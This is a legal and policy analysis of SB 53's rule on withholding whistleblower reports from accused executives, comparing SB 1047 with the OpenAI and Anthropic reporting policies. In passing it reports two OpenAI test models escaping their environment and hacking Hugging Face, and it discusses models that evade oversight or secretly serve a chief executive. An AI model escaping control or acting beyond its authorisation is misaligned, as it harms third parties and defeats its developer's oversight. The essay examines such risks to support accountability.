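# Withholding whistleblower reports from the officers and directors they accuse

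## How internal reports travel, and why the accused is left out

A whistleblowing hotline lets employees report suspected wrongdoing to their employer without going through their own manager. A small staff receives the reports, looks into them and passes summaries up to the company's leaders. Because a report may accuse one of those leaders, many hotline policies and some statutes include an exception for the accused. Under this exception, an executive or board member whom a report accuses need not receive it or, in a stricter form, must not receive it.

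California included such an exception in SB 53, its 2025 statute on advanced artificial intelligence. On its face, the exception allows a company to withhold a report from the officer or director it accuses but does not require it to. This is easy enough to apply to one vice-president among many, but harder to apply to a chief executive, who may sit on the board that receives the reports, employ the people who handle them, and know the staff well enough to guess who wrote one.

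### Officers, directors and the board

Officers are the senior executives who run a company day to day, such as the chief executive and the general counsel (its top lawyer). Directors are the members of the board, which oversees the officers. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and approves the company's biggest decisions. Directors hold these powers only together, by majority vote, so a single director can ask questions but cannot give the company orders. Boards hand much of their detailed work to small committees of directors. An audit committee, for instance, checks the accounts and in many companies also receives the hotline summaries.

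A chief executive is often also a director, and so sits on the board that supervises the chief executive. Majority voting and a few common practices limit this conflict of interest. On a board of seven, the other six can outvote the chief executive on anything. Directors customarily leave the room when the board discusses their own pay or conduct, and written policy often requires it. Boards also recruit independent directors, who have no executive job at the company and no material tie to it or its management. These directors hold some meetings without any executives present.

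A board's control over its chief executive is imperfect. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who was both chief executive and a director, in November 2023, and he was chief executive again within days. A more common weakness is that directors meet only a handful of times a year and rely mostly on papers that the officers prepare. To supervise a chief executive, a board needs a source of facts that the chief executive does not control, and a hotline can provide one.

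### From submission to outcome

Most hotlines follow a similar course. An employee fills in a web form or calls a phone line, often one run by an outside vendor. The system issues a case number and a password so that even an anonymous reporter can log in later to read and answer questions. A case manager opens the report first, checks whether it belongs in the channel, how urgent it is and whom it accuses, and then decides who sees it next. A rule excluding the accused has to take effect at this step, or the accused may receive the report before anyone can withhold it.

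The case then goes to an investigator, who may come from the legal, compliance or human resources department or, for serious matters, from an outside law firm. The investigator secures documents and messages, interviews witnesses, puts the allegation to the accused (usually late, once the evidence is safe) and writes up the findings. Someone with authority over the matter may then impose discipline, change a procedure or do nothing. The reporter hears that the case has closed, but often little more, and the board or one of its committees sees it in a periodic summary.

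SB 53 requires two of these steps. According to the text on the legal site FindLaw, a covered company must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done. It must also share the "disclosures and responses" (the reports and what the company did about them) with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The exception for the accused applies to this quarterly sharing.

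A report can be anonymous, so that even the recipient does not know who made it, or confidential, so that the recipient knows but undertakes not to tell others. Confidentiality depends on the recipient keeping that promise, which is a particular concern when the report is about a chief executive, because the recipient may work for the accused. Anonymity avoids this problem but slows down follow-up questions, and the contents of the report may still point to the reporter. For example, an account of a meeting with four people in the room points to those four. SB 53 requires covered companies to offer an anonymous channel but has no matching rule on confidentiality. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the law does not expressly bar a company from trying to find out who reported.

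### SB 53 and the companies it covers

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and run the internal channel. The duty to run the channel falls on a "large frontier developer". AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act names no companies, and older estimates of how many it covers are out of date. LawAI counted only one, OpenAI, as of 26 January 2026. The think tank Brookings estimated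 five to eight, although the same article says that no existing model had reached the computing threshold, which would mean that the act covered none. By late 2026 at least two companies act as though the law covers them. Anthropic introduced a framework written to meet it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), and OpenAI (2026) published its own in May. Google and Meta very probably qualify too, since both earn far more than $500 million and the research group Epoch AI counts them among the world's top frontier developers. xAI probably qualifies as well. Its own revenue was running below $1 billion a year in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, but SpaceX has since bought it, and the revenue of affiliates counts. The list may change again. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, write that California is still settling which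 companies to cover, and the state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027.

### A fictional case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a large frontier developer tests models for dangerous abilities. Under the company's published safety framework, staff may not use a new model widely inside the company until it has been tested for the ability to get around monitoring of its own actions. The chief executive orders a new model into internal use without this test. Twelve other people know this, including the evaluator, who reports it through the company's anonymous channel. The chief executive is one of the board's seven directors and appoints the staff who process the reports.

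This would breach both SB 53 and company policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes safety frameworks as documents that define thresholds of dangerous capability, commit the developer to tests of whether a model has crossed one, and specify the consequence if it has. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, which must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

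The evaluator therefore does not have to show that the model could kill anyone. The channel is open to any "covered employee" (someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents) who believes in good faith that the company broke the act. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that group, but a person who tests models for dangerous abilities fits almost any reading of it. Zhu found that Anthropic's SB 53 framework had gone through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that the three earlier ones were no longer on the portal that hosts it. Anyone alleging a skipped test would do well to keep a copy of the version they need, which is the one in force at the time.

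Outsiders would probably never notice this breach. They can sometimes catch a public one. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes. Internal use is harder for outsiders to see. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that this triggered none of the act's disclosure rules, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation. Large developers do send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, through a portal described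 on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But if nobody ran a test, there is no result to include in the summary, so the twelve are almost the only people who could tell the board or the state.

The evaluator could also go straight to the Attorney General, and SB 53 protects that choice, but insiders may hesitate to make it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite a survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents, so the result is weak evidence of how common this view is. Still, it suggests that the internal channel matters more to some employees.

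### Reasons to withhold the report, and reasons not to

If the staff sent the evaluator's report to the chief executive along with everybody else, the chief executive could punish the evaluator. SB 53 forbids this. Once an employee shows that retaliation for the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the employee has to establish the link first. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal to be retaliation, and that colleagues draw their own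 conclusions.

LawAI identifies two further weaknesses in the legal protection. First, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe", a higher standard, to be protected from retaliation under SB 53. An honest reporter with thin grounds could therefore lose anonymity and have no claim under the act. Second, the state's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, but it comes after the damage, whereas withholding the report from the accused gives them less to retaliate against.

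The evidence is also at risk. In the example, it consists of the chief executive's messages giving the order, a gap in the records where a test result should be, and the memories of twelve people. With advance warning, the chief executive could delete the messages, have the test run late and the result filed as if it had been on time, or speak to the twelve people before the investigator does. Steering the inquiry would be even easier. The chief executive might pick the investigator, or narrow the question from whether anyone skipped a required test to whether the model did any harm. Even an honest inquiry into the narrower question could miss the breach.

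However, the accused may have a good answer. For example, the framework might allow an equivalent test, and another team might have run it without the evaluator having any way to know. A short conversation would then have resolved the case. In any event, fairness requires giving the chief executive a chance to respond before the board acts on a finding, and a chief executive who is also a director may claim the right to see whatever the other directors see.

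Withholding a report can also delay the response. A chief executive can have a model switched off with one message. Six directors have to learn of the problem, meet and vote, and if they learn of it only through the quarterly sharing, up to three months may pass first. This objection is strongest when the accused does not know of the danger. A chief executive whose subordinate had quietly skipped the test would want to hear about it and would probably act. In the example, the chief executive gave the order and already knows that nobody ran the test, so the report would add little except that somebody had objected. If the model has meanwhile done something alarming, the staff can tell the chief executive about it without passing on the accusation.

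Both objections are more about when the chief executive should learn of the allegation than about whether to have an exception. The danger to the evidence is greatest in the first days and mostly passes once an investigator has copies of the documents. The accused can then answer without much risk to the inquiry. The danger to the evaluator lasts longer, since a chief executive who holds a grudge can retaliate at the next round of promotions.

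The case for withholding also assumes that taking the chief executive off the distribution list really does keep the report from the chief executive. Three conditions could defeat it, and all of them hold in the example:

1. The accused has a seat on the board. The other six directors must receive the report, discuss it and act on it without a colleague who normally gets the same papers and attends the same meetings.
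2. The accused has power over the staff. The people who open, sort and investigate the report owe their jobs to the person it accuses. LawAI warns that employees may not use a channel at all if it belongs to an executive whom they might need to report.
3. The accused can infer the reporter. The chief executive knows who the twelve are, and may need only an investigator's question or an unexplained closed session of the board to conclude that one of them has reported, and then to work out which.

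## The exception in SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 put its whistleblower rules into California's Labor Code. Section 1107.1(e)(2) contains both the duty to share reports and the exception to it. In the text on FindLaw, subparagraph (A) provides that disclosures and responses "shall be shared with officers and directors" at least once each quarter. Under subparagraph (B), if a covered employee "has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director" in a disclosure or response, "subparagraph (A) shall not apply with respect to that ...".

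(B) only lifts the duty in (A) for an accused officer or director. A company that has received the evaluator's report need not send it to the chief executive, but (B) does not forbid the company from doing so. The drafters could have written a ban, as they did twice a few lines earlier, where a developer "shall not" adopt a policy that stops covered employees from reporting and "shall not" enter into a contract that blocks certain other disclosures.

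The exception removes only the accused officer or director from the list of recipients. In the fictional case, the company must still send the report to the other six directors and to every other officer, including the general counsel, who probably reports to the chief executive. Subdivision (e) does not stop any of them from passing it on. The act also does not define "officer", so a company has to decide whether someone like its head of research is one.

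Read literally, (B) is also broader than it needs to be. Once a covered employee has accused an officer, (A) stops applying to that officer for every report, with no end date. A company could rely on one old allegation to stop sending that officer any reports. The drafters probably meant to exclude only the report that makes the accusation, but they did not include that limit.

The act does not specify who decides when the exception applies. Reports "shall be shared", but the act does not specify who must share them, and (B) takes effect as soon as an employee has made the allegation. In practice, that leaves the decision to the case manager. The act does not require the company to record that decision or tell the reporter about it. The monthly update must cover the status of the investigation and the actions taken, but it need not name the people who have seen the report.

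Another gap is that (A) and (B) cover only the quarterly sharing. Neither deals with a case manager who shows the evaluator's report to the chief executive on the day it arrives.

Directors and officers probably must get the actual reports under SB 53. The act refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, and its drafters wrote "summary" elsewhere when they meant one, for example in the rule on sending risk assessments to the state. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's client note, instead says that they get summaries. Full reports help an independent director who wants to judge the allegation, but they also show every identifying detail to the chief executive's closest colleagues.

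### Whether a "reasonable" process must exclude the accused

The best argument that the accused must not receive the report relies on paragraph (e)(1), which requires "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose" a danger or a violation. A process that sends reports to the people accused in them is arguably not reasonable, since few employees would dare to use it. On this view, (B) only removes the duty to send the report to the accused, and the requirement that the process be "reasonable" forbids sending it.

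Other parts of the act lend this some support. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and its findings call whistleblower protections a key instrument of transparency. A judge considering a temporary injunction must also weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees. This suggests that the Legislature wanted a channel that people would use.

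In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) stated directly that disclosures to the accused officer or director "are prohibited". This bill analysis is the best evidence for the stricter reading, that the rule is a ban, and California courts do consult such documents when a statute is ambiguous. But the statement is probably only a loose paraphrase. The analysis describes what triggers the exception in almost exactly the enacted wording, which suggests that the committee's staff had "shall not apply" in front of them and not a stricter clause that somebody later removed. The item is careless elsewhere too, since it is number 36 in a list and refers the reader to "the disclosures described in 36" when it plainly means 35. Three months earlier, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) had summarised the rule as requiring the company to share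 reports with officers and directors "except as to any officer or director accused of wrongdoing", which fits a rule under which the accused need not receive the report.

The argument from "reasonable" is also open to challenge, because the word describes the process through which an employee discloses something, while (e)(2) specifically covers who receives the disclosure afterwards, and courts generally prefer specific provisions to general ones. "Anonymously" does not resolve the question either, because a report can reach the accused without the employee's name on it.

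A court might still accept the argument in an extreme case. A written procedure that sent the chief executive every report about the chief executive would be hard to call reasonable. But a single leak by one case manager does not show that the company failed in its duty to provide a reasonable process. So the exception is more naturally read as allowing the company to withhold the report from the accused, and a rule requiring it to do so would have to come from somewhere else.

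### Six reports

The following reports illustrate the gaps. Each could arise from the skipped test in the fictional case or from a similar event.

In the simplest case, the report names the chief executive as the person who ordered the model into use without the test. The exception applies, so the company need not send the chief executive the report, though it may. The other officers and directors receive it either way.

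A cautious evaluator who leaves out the officer's name in the hope of attracting less attention may lose the exception. A report of an order that only the chief executive has authority to give can fairly be read as accusing the chief executive, but the case manager has to know who holds that authority and be willing to draw the conclusion. If the evaluator writes only that "the company" began using the model without the test, the report accuses no officer. Subparagraph (A) then applies in full, and the company must send the report to the chief executive at the next quarterly sharing.

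Suppose instead that the evaluator blames the manager of the testing team, who is not an officer and was following the chief executive's order. The manager has no right to the report under (A), so (B) changes nothing for the manager, and nothing stops an officer from showing the manager the report. The company must also send the report to the chief executive. Junior employees may often see only the last step in a chain of instructions, so reports about conduct that a chief executive ordered could commonly reach the chief executive this way.

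If a report accuses the whole board, for example of jointly approving the use of the untested model, the company need not send it to any of the seven directors. The chief executive is one of them, and "that officer or director" most naturally means the person and not the post, so the company need not send the chief executive the report as an officer either. It must still send the report to the remaining officers, who all work for the chief executive and have no authority over the board. If the report also accused all of those officers, the company would not have to share it with anyone, because the act names no substitute recipient. The evaluator could still go to the Attorney General.

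An investigator may also discover the chief executive's role after the evaluator has accused only the testing manager, for instance by finding the message in which the chief executive gave the order. The finding would appear in the company's response, which subparagraph (A) requires the company to share. Subparagraph (B) covers wrongdoing that a covered employee has alleged "in a disclosure or response", and the company normally produces the response. If the investigator is also a covered employee, such as a member of the safety team, writing the finding into the response could therefore count as making the allegation. An outside lawyer or someone in human resources would probably not be a covered employee, and the company would then have to send the chief executive a document that sets out the evidence against them. A careful investigator could work around this defect in the wording by asking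 the evaluator, through the case system, to add the allegation, or by asking a covered employee to file a new report.

The final example is a report that a leader is directing a model to do harm, such as a chief executive using the company's model to break into a competitor's systems. Paragraph (e)(1) covers only reports of a danger from a "catastrophic risk" or of a violation of the act's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A model that hacks a competitor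 on the chief executive's instructions does none of these. LawAI concludes that the definition leaves out any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, whatever the scale. The weapons category applies even when a human directs the model, so it would cover a leader who used a model to help make a biological weapon.

An employee could argue that a model which secretly serves the chief executive is evading its developer's control, because the developer is the company, not its chief executive. That argument is weak if the chief executive has authority to give the model instructions. The employee has a stronger argument if the company has breached the transparency rules. If the company's published framework requires a review before staff give a model that kind of access, and the chief executive skipped it, the company has failed to comply with its framework and the report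 belongs in the channel. A report that the company made a materially false statement about following its framework also belongs there. Without such a breach, the act does not require the company to take the report, and neither the duty to share nor the exception applies.

### The wording in SB 1047

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, had a different exception. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Its final text would have required a developer to share each disclosure and response, at least once a quarter, with officers and directors "whose acts or omissions are not implicated by the disclosure or response". SB 53's exception depends on whether an employee has made an accusation, while SB 1047's depended on whether the document pointed to something the officer had done or failed to do, regardless of who had noticed it.

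The change makes a difference in several of the six cases.

| Report | Must the company send it to the chief executive under SB 53? | Under SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the chief executive | No | No |
| Describes a decision only the chief executive could take | Probably not, but yes if it blames only "the company" | No, if the decision is clearly theirs |
| Accuses a manager who is not an officer | Yes | Yes, unless it also implicates the chief executive, for example for poor supervision |
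| Accuses the whole board | No | No |
| Investigators find the chief executive's role | Probably yes, unless a covered employee makes the allegation | No, once the response implicates them |
| Chief executive directs a model to commit a crime | Usually outside the channel | No, but it belongs in the channel and goes to the others |

The last row differs because SB 1047's channel covered reports that the developer had broken the bill's own safety rules or "any other law". A report that a chief executive had used a model to hack a competitor would almost certainly have qualified if the developer was responsible for the hacking.

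SB 1047's wording had drawbacks too. "Omissions" is a broad word. When a company skips a required test, every director has arguably failed to supervise it, so a case manager who read the word literally might conclude that the company need not send the report to anybody on the board. Deciding whether someone is "implicated" also takes more judgement than deciding whether something is "alleged", and the person deciding may work for the chief executive. A case manager who wants to do the chief executive a favour can more easily decide that a vague report does not implicate the chief executive than deny that a report naming the chief executive makes an accusation.

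Even so, SB 1047 would have been the better rule for the evaluator, because it did not depend on how the evaluator phrased the report. It left the accused off the list of officers and directors who had to receive a report, but it did not forbid the company from telling them. SB 1047 also required developers to keep disclosures and responses for at least seven years, while SB 53 has no such rule for its channel. After a leak, a record of what the company received and how it responded would be useful evidence, but under SB 53 the company may have deleted it.

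### How the wording changed in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to *CA SB53* (2025) on the legislative tracker LegiScan. Judging by the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the 27 March version had already replaced SB 1047's test with one based on whether a report accused the officer or director. Any employee could then use the reporting channel, but only to report a "critical risk", which later became "catastrophic risk".

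Legislators narrowed the exception's trigger at the end of the session. The July analysis describes the exception as applying if "an employee" has alleged wrongdoing, but the enacted text uses "a covered employee". San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* dates the wider change to 2–5 September, when legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill. Earlier drafts had protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The final text protects only covered employees, whom the act defines by their responsibilities at work.

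As a result, the exception now depends on the job of a person whose identity the company is not supposed to know. Some of the twelve other people who know about the skipped test may be ordinary engineers who are not covered employees. LawAI thinks any employee can most likely use the channel to report a violation of the law. But if one of these engineers uses it to accuse the chief executive, no covered employee has made an allegation, so (B) does not literally apply. (A) probably does not apply either, because it covers the process "required by this subdivision", and the act requires that process only for covered employees. A company can hardly check whether an anonymous reporter is covered, so the sensible course is to treat every reporter as covered.

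The documents from those last weeks suggest that few legislators were thinking about the exception. The September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen ways amendments had narrowed the bill, including the removal of contractors. Its summary of the internal channel mentions the monthly updates but omits the quarterly sharing and the exception. Business groups attacked the whistleblower rules, but their complaint was about having a special regime at all. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 5 September version, quotes at length a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test. A judge using this history to interpret (B)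 would find little beyond the two committee summaries, which support different readings.

### Whether anyone could sue over a leaked report

Section 1107.1 gives employees some strong procedural tools. A court may award reasonable attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins an action for "a violation of this section", which includes subdivision (e). In a civil or administrative case, a covered employee may ask the superior court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, which is a low bar. An appeal does not suspend the order.

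All of these tools require a violation. A company would clearly violate (e) if it had no anonymous channel, never sent the monthly updates, or kept the evaluator's report from the six directors whom it does not accuse. But if (B) only means that the accused need not receive the report, a company that sends it to the accused chief executive anyway has not violated (e). A suit over sending it would have to rely on the argument from "reasonable", which would be much stronger against a standing practice than against a single disclosure.

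Even if a plaintiff won that argument, the injunction would usually arrive after the chief executive had read the report, because it is available once a violation "has occurred". A judge could order the company to change its procedure or stop circulating the report, but could not undo the disclosure. The evaluator would also have to serve notice of the petition on the company, and so would probably lose the anonymity that the case was meant to protect. The section does not set a sum for damages, and a leak with no retaliation may cause no loss that a court could easily measure.

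If the chief executive retaliates, the evaluator has a much better claim under subdivision (a), which bans retaliation. The leak would be evidence that the chief executive knew of the report. The remedies are cumulative, so the evaluator could combine this claim with others under California law.

Public enforcement is less clear, because the final text of SB 53 does not settle which entity is responsible for it. Before the bill passed, the Assembly Appropriations Committee warned that it "does not clearly specify the entity responsible" for enforcing the whistleblower protections. The warning appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the floor analysis of the 2 September version. A later analysis on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that collects the bill's versions and votes, repeats the warning but also projects enforcement costs of an unknown amount for the Labor Commissioner.

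One possible penalty is the Labor Commissioner's fine of up to $10,000. LawAI places this fine in section 1102.5(f), part of California's general whistleblower statute, and treats it as the government penalty for breaching whistleblower protections, including those in SB 53. That reading makes sense for retaliation. It is less clear that the fine applies to a company that only runs its reporting channel badly, because section 1107.1 sets no fine of its own and does not mention this one. The fine would not apply to a leak that breaks no rule.

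The larger penalty, up to $1 million per violation, does not cover breaches of the Labor Code rules on the channel. The Attorney General can seek it only when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. SB 1047 was stronger here too. It placed the channel in the same chapter as the safety rules and let the Attorney General sue for an injunction and damages over any violation of that chapter. But its exception did not forbid disclosure to the accused either, so disclosure alone might not have been a violation.

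Clarification may be slow. SB 53 gives no agency a specific power to write rules for the internal channel, and according to LawAI's 2026 analysis, courts may have to settle even who counts as a covered employee. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Because these are reports that reached the state, they would not normally include one that stayed inside a company and was passed to the executive it accused.

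A leak could expose a company to the $1 million penalty in one way, by breaching the company's own framework. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework the internal governance practices that ensure the framework is carried out. Suppose a company's framework promises that a report about the chief executive will go to an independent director and be kept from the chief executive. If the case manager sends it to the chief executive anyway, the company has failed to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can sue. The promise would then be easier to enforce than the statute's exception, but only if it is in the framework, because the state has no power to enforce an internal policy.

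## Where AI developers' policies send a report about the chief executive

SB 53 allows a company to withhold a report from an accused chief executive but does not require it to, so the company's own reporting policy largely determines where the report goes. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies detailed enough to show where such a report would go. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have published general codes of conduct or less. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's has a rule for an accused chief executive, although a willing case manager could apply some of their clauses in that case.

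### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published a revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). A team called Compliance manages the hotline. The policy divides reports into "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns", which OpenAI handles differently (OpenAI, 2026).

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal department or the company's security investigators, or through the Integrity Line. The policy gives these as examples, and none is a director or board committee. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then assigns the case to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, "after confirming no conflicts of interest exist".

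This conflict check is the closest thing in the policy to an exception for the accused. An honest case manager would conclude that the chief executive cannot run an inquiry into their own conduct. But the policy does not define a conflict, so it is unclear whether an investigator has one merely because their manager's manager reports to the accused. On a strict reading, almost everyone at the company has a conflict and only the board or an outside firm could investigate, while on a loose reading only the chief executive has one.

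The check also concerns who investigates, not who may read the report. OpenAI promises to share information only "on a strict need-to-know basis". An accused chief executive has no need to know of the allegation in the first days, so Compliance could rely on this promise to withhold the report. But Compliance could also decide that a chief executive needs to know about any serious allegation inside the company. The policy doesn't explicitly allow or forbid sharing a report with the person it accuses.

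OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are, but the policy does not make an accusation against a senior leader a reason to do so. The last steps of the process also fit a chief executive badly. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues, such as human resources, and then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. This works when the accused is an engineer, but a chief executive has no manager except the board. The investigator would have to work out that the phrase means the board, and then approach the directors without any instruction to do so.

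AI Safety Concerns also go to Compliance, but they do not lead to a formal investigation. Compliance works with subject-matter experts to check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. It may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision in which the right people were already involved. Otherwise, it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (staff who advise OpenAI's leaders on safety) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy does not mention a conflict check for AI Safety Concerns.

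This design is risky for a report about the chief executive, though it suits an ordinary disagreement about how much testing a model needs. An order from the chief executive looks very much like a decision by the right decision maker, so Compliance could close the matter at the first step. "Senior leadership" could mean the accused. Of the three possible destinations, only the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board, and its independence from the chief executive is fairly recent. Sam Altman was a member from its creation in May 2024 until that September.

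Compliance could treat the evaluator's report in the fictional case as either misconduct or a safety concern. The policy counts an intentional violation of OpenAI's policies on safe development and testing as misconduct, but it also lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, as an example of an AI Safety Concern. If the evaluator wrote mainly about the danger of using an untested model, Compliance would probably treat the report as a safety concern. If the evaluator wrote that the chief executive knowingly ordered staff to skip a required test, Compliance should treat it as misconduct, and the conflict check would apply. An evaluator at OpenAI would therefore do well to allege the intentional violation explicitly and ask that the report go to the Safety and Security Committee. SB 53's exception has the same weakness, because it also depends on how the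 employee phrases the report.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise to employees in the European Union. In an appendix to the policy, it says it will not disclose a reporter's identity, or information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone beyond "authorized personnel" without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. If only thirteen people could have written a report, giving it to the chief executive might well break that promise, unless the chief executive counts as authorised. For some reports, the promise comes close to a rule that the accused must not receive them. The main text, which would apply to an evaluator in California, contains no such promise.

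The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch co-leads, reviewed the policy two weeks after its release. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer and found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations on the previous version. But AIWI noted that the policy has no separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and the executives, and it found no way for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome to take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee.

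AIWI lists the missing escalation process among four SB 53 requirements that the policy does not commit OpenAI to meeting. The act does require the other three, which are monthly updates, quarterly sharing with officers and directors, and notice to employees of their rights. But it does not require a separate escalation process, so OpenAI can comply without one. AIWI's criticism is better understood as a concern about whether employees will trust the channel. It warned that well-informed insiders may avoid it, especially for reports about senior leaders.

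AIWI described its assessment as preliminary and acknowledged that OpenAI may follow practices that the policy doesn't mention. Compliance could well have an internal procedure for accusations against the chief executive. But an evaluator deciding whether to report would have to trust that the procedure exists, and people about to accuse their chief executive are unlikely to have that trust.

### Anthropic's route around one executive

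Anthropic's public reporting rules cover only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive who implements the RSP. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, makes judgement calls on what the policy means, and receives reports of breaches. Someone who reports a breach will therefore often be criticising a decision the RSO approved. Anthropic has changed its rules several times, and every version has offered some way to bypass the RSO but no way to bypass the chief executive.

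An Anthropic employee described the company's reporting channel in an online discussion in 2024, before Anthropic had published a policy on it. By default, a report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Sam McCandlish. An employee who did not want McCandlish to handle the report could take it to the board, where the responsible director was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's President. Another participant replied that they would want a director who was neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, in case the concern was about him.

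The employee agreed that this made sense. They thought that taking a concern about Dario Amodei to his sister would be fine, but accepted that it might be uncomfortable. They said that if they had to make such a report that day, they would email another director, and they offered to suggest adding that option to the policy. The employee was giving their own understanding of the policy and could not speak for the company. Someone else asked whether any director was independent enough to give criticism of the Amodeis a fair hearing. Participants pointed to one director whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had selected and another whom investors had probably chosen.

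Anthropic published the policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees reported anonymously through software from an outside vendor, NAVEX, and the reports went to Jared Kaplan, who had become the RSO. Employees were still to send reports about the RSO's own behaviour directly to the President. That exception did not cover reports about the chief executive, so they went to Kaplan by default. Kaplan and both Amodeis are co-founders of the company.

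Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. According to its update log, the revision expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. An employee can now choose which of several named leaders receives the report, but the public copy redacts the names. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the list includes an independent director or whether Anthropic adopted the employee's suggestion from 2024.

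Letting the evaluator choose who receives the report is better than having a fixed recipient. The evaluator knows whom the report accuses and can avoid that person without relying on a case manager to notice the conflict and dare to act on it. This works however the evaluator words the report. But if every leader on the list answers to the chief executive, the evaluator can only choose among the chief executive's subordinates. The choice also determines only who opens the report. That leader may still pass it to the chief executive or need the chief executive's staff to investigate it.

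The RSP itself sets minimum standards for this channel. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and it was still the current version on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated the page that hosts it. The same page still linked to the reporting policy from February. The clause on noncompliance reporting contains two rules about who receives a report:

- Staff must have a choice of recipients. Besides the RSO, they must be able to pick an executive who is not the RSO's subordinate.
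- If a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO", at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

Neither rule protects a person who reports the chief executive. An executive who does not answer to the RSO may well answer to the chief executive, and the wording would even allow that executive to be the chief executive. The second rule applies only to reports about the RSO, and it adds a recipient without removing the RSO, who may still receive the report. In that respect it is weaker than SB 53's exception, which removes the accused from the list of people who must receive the report.

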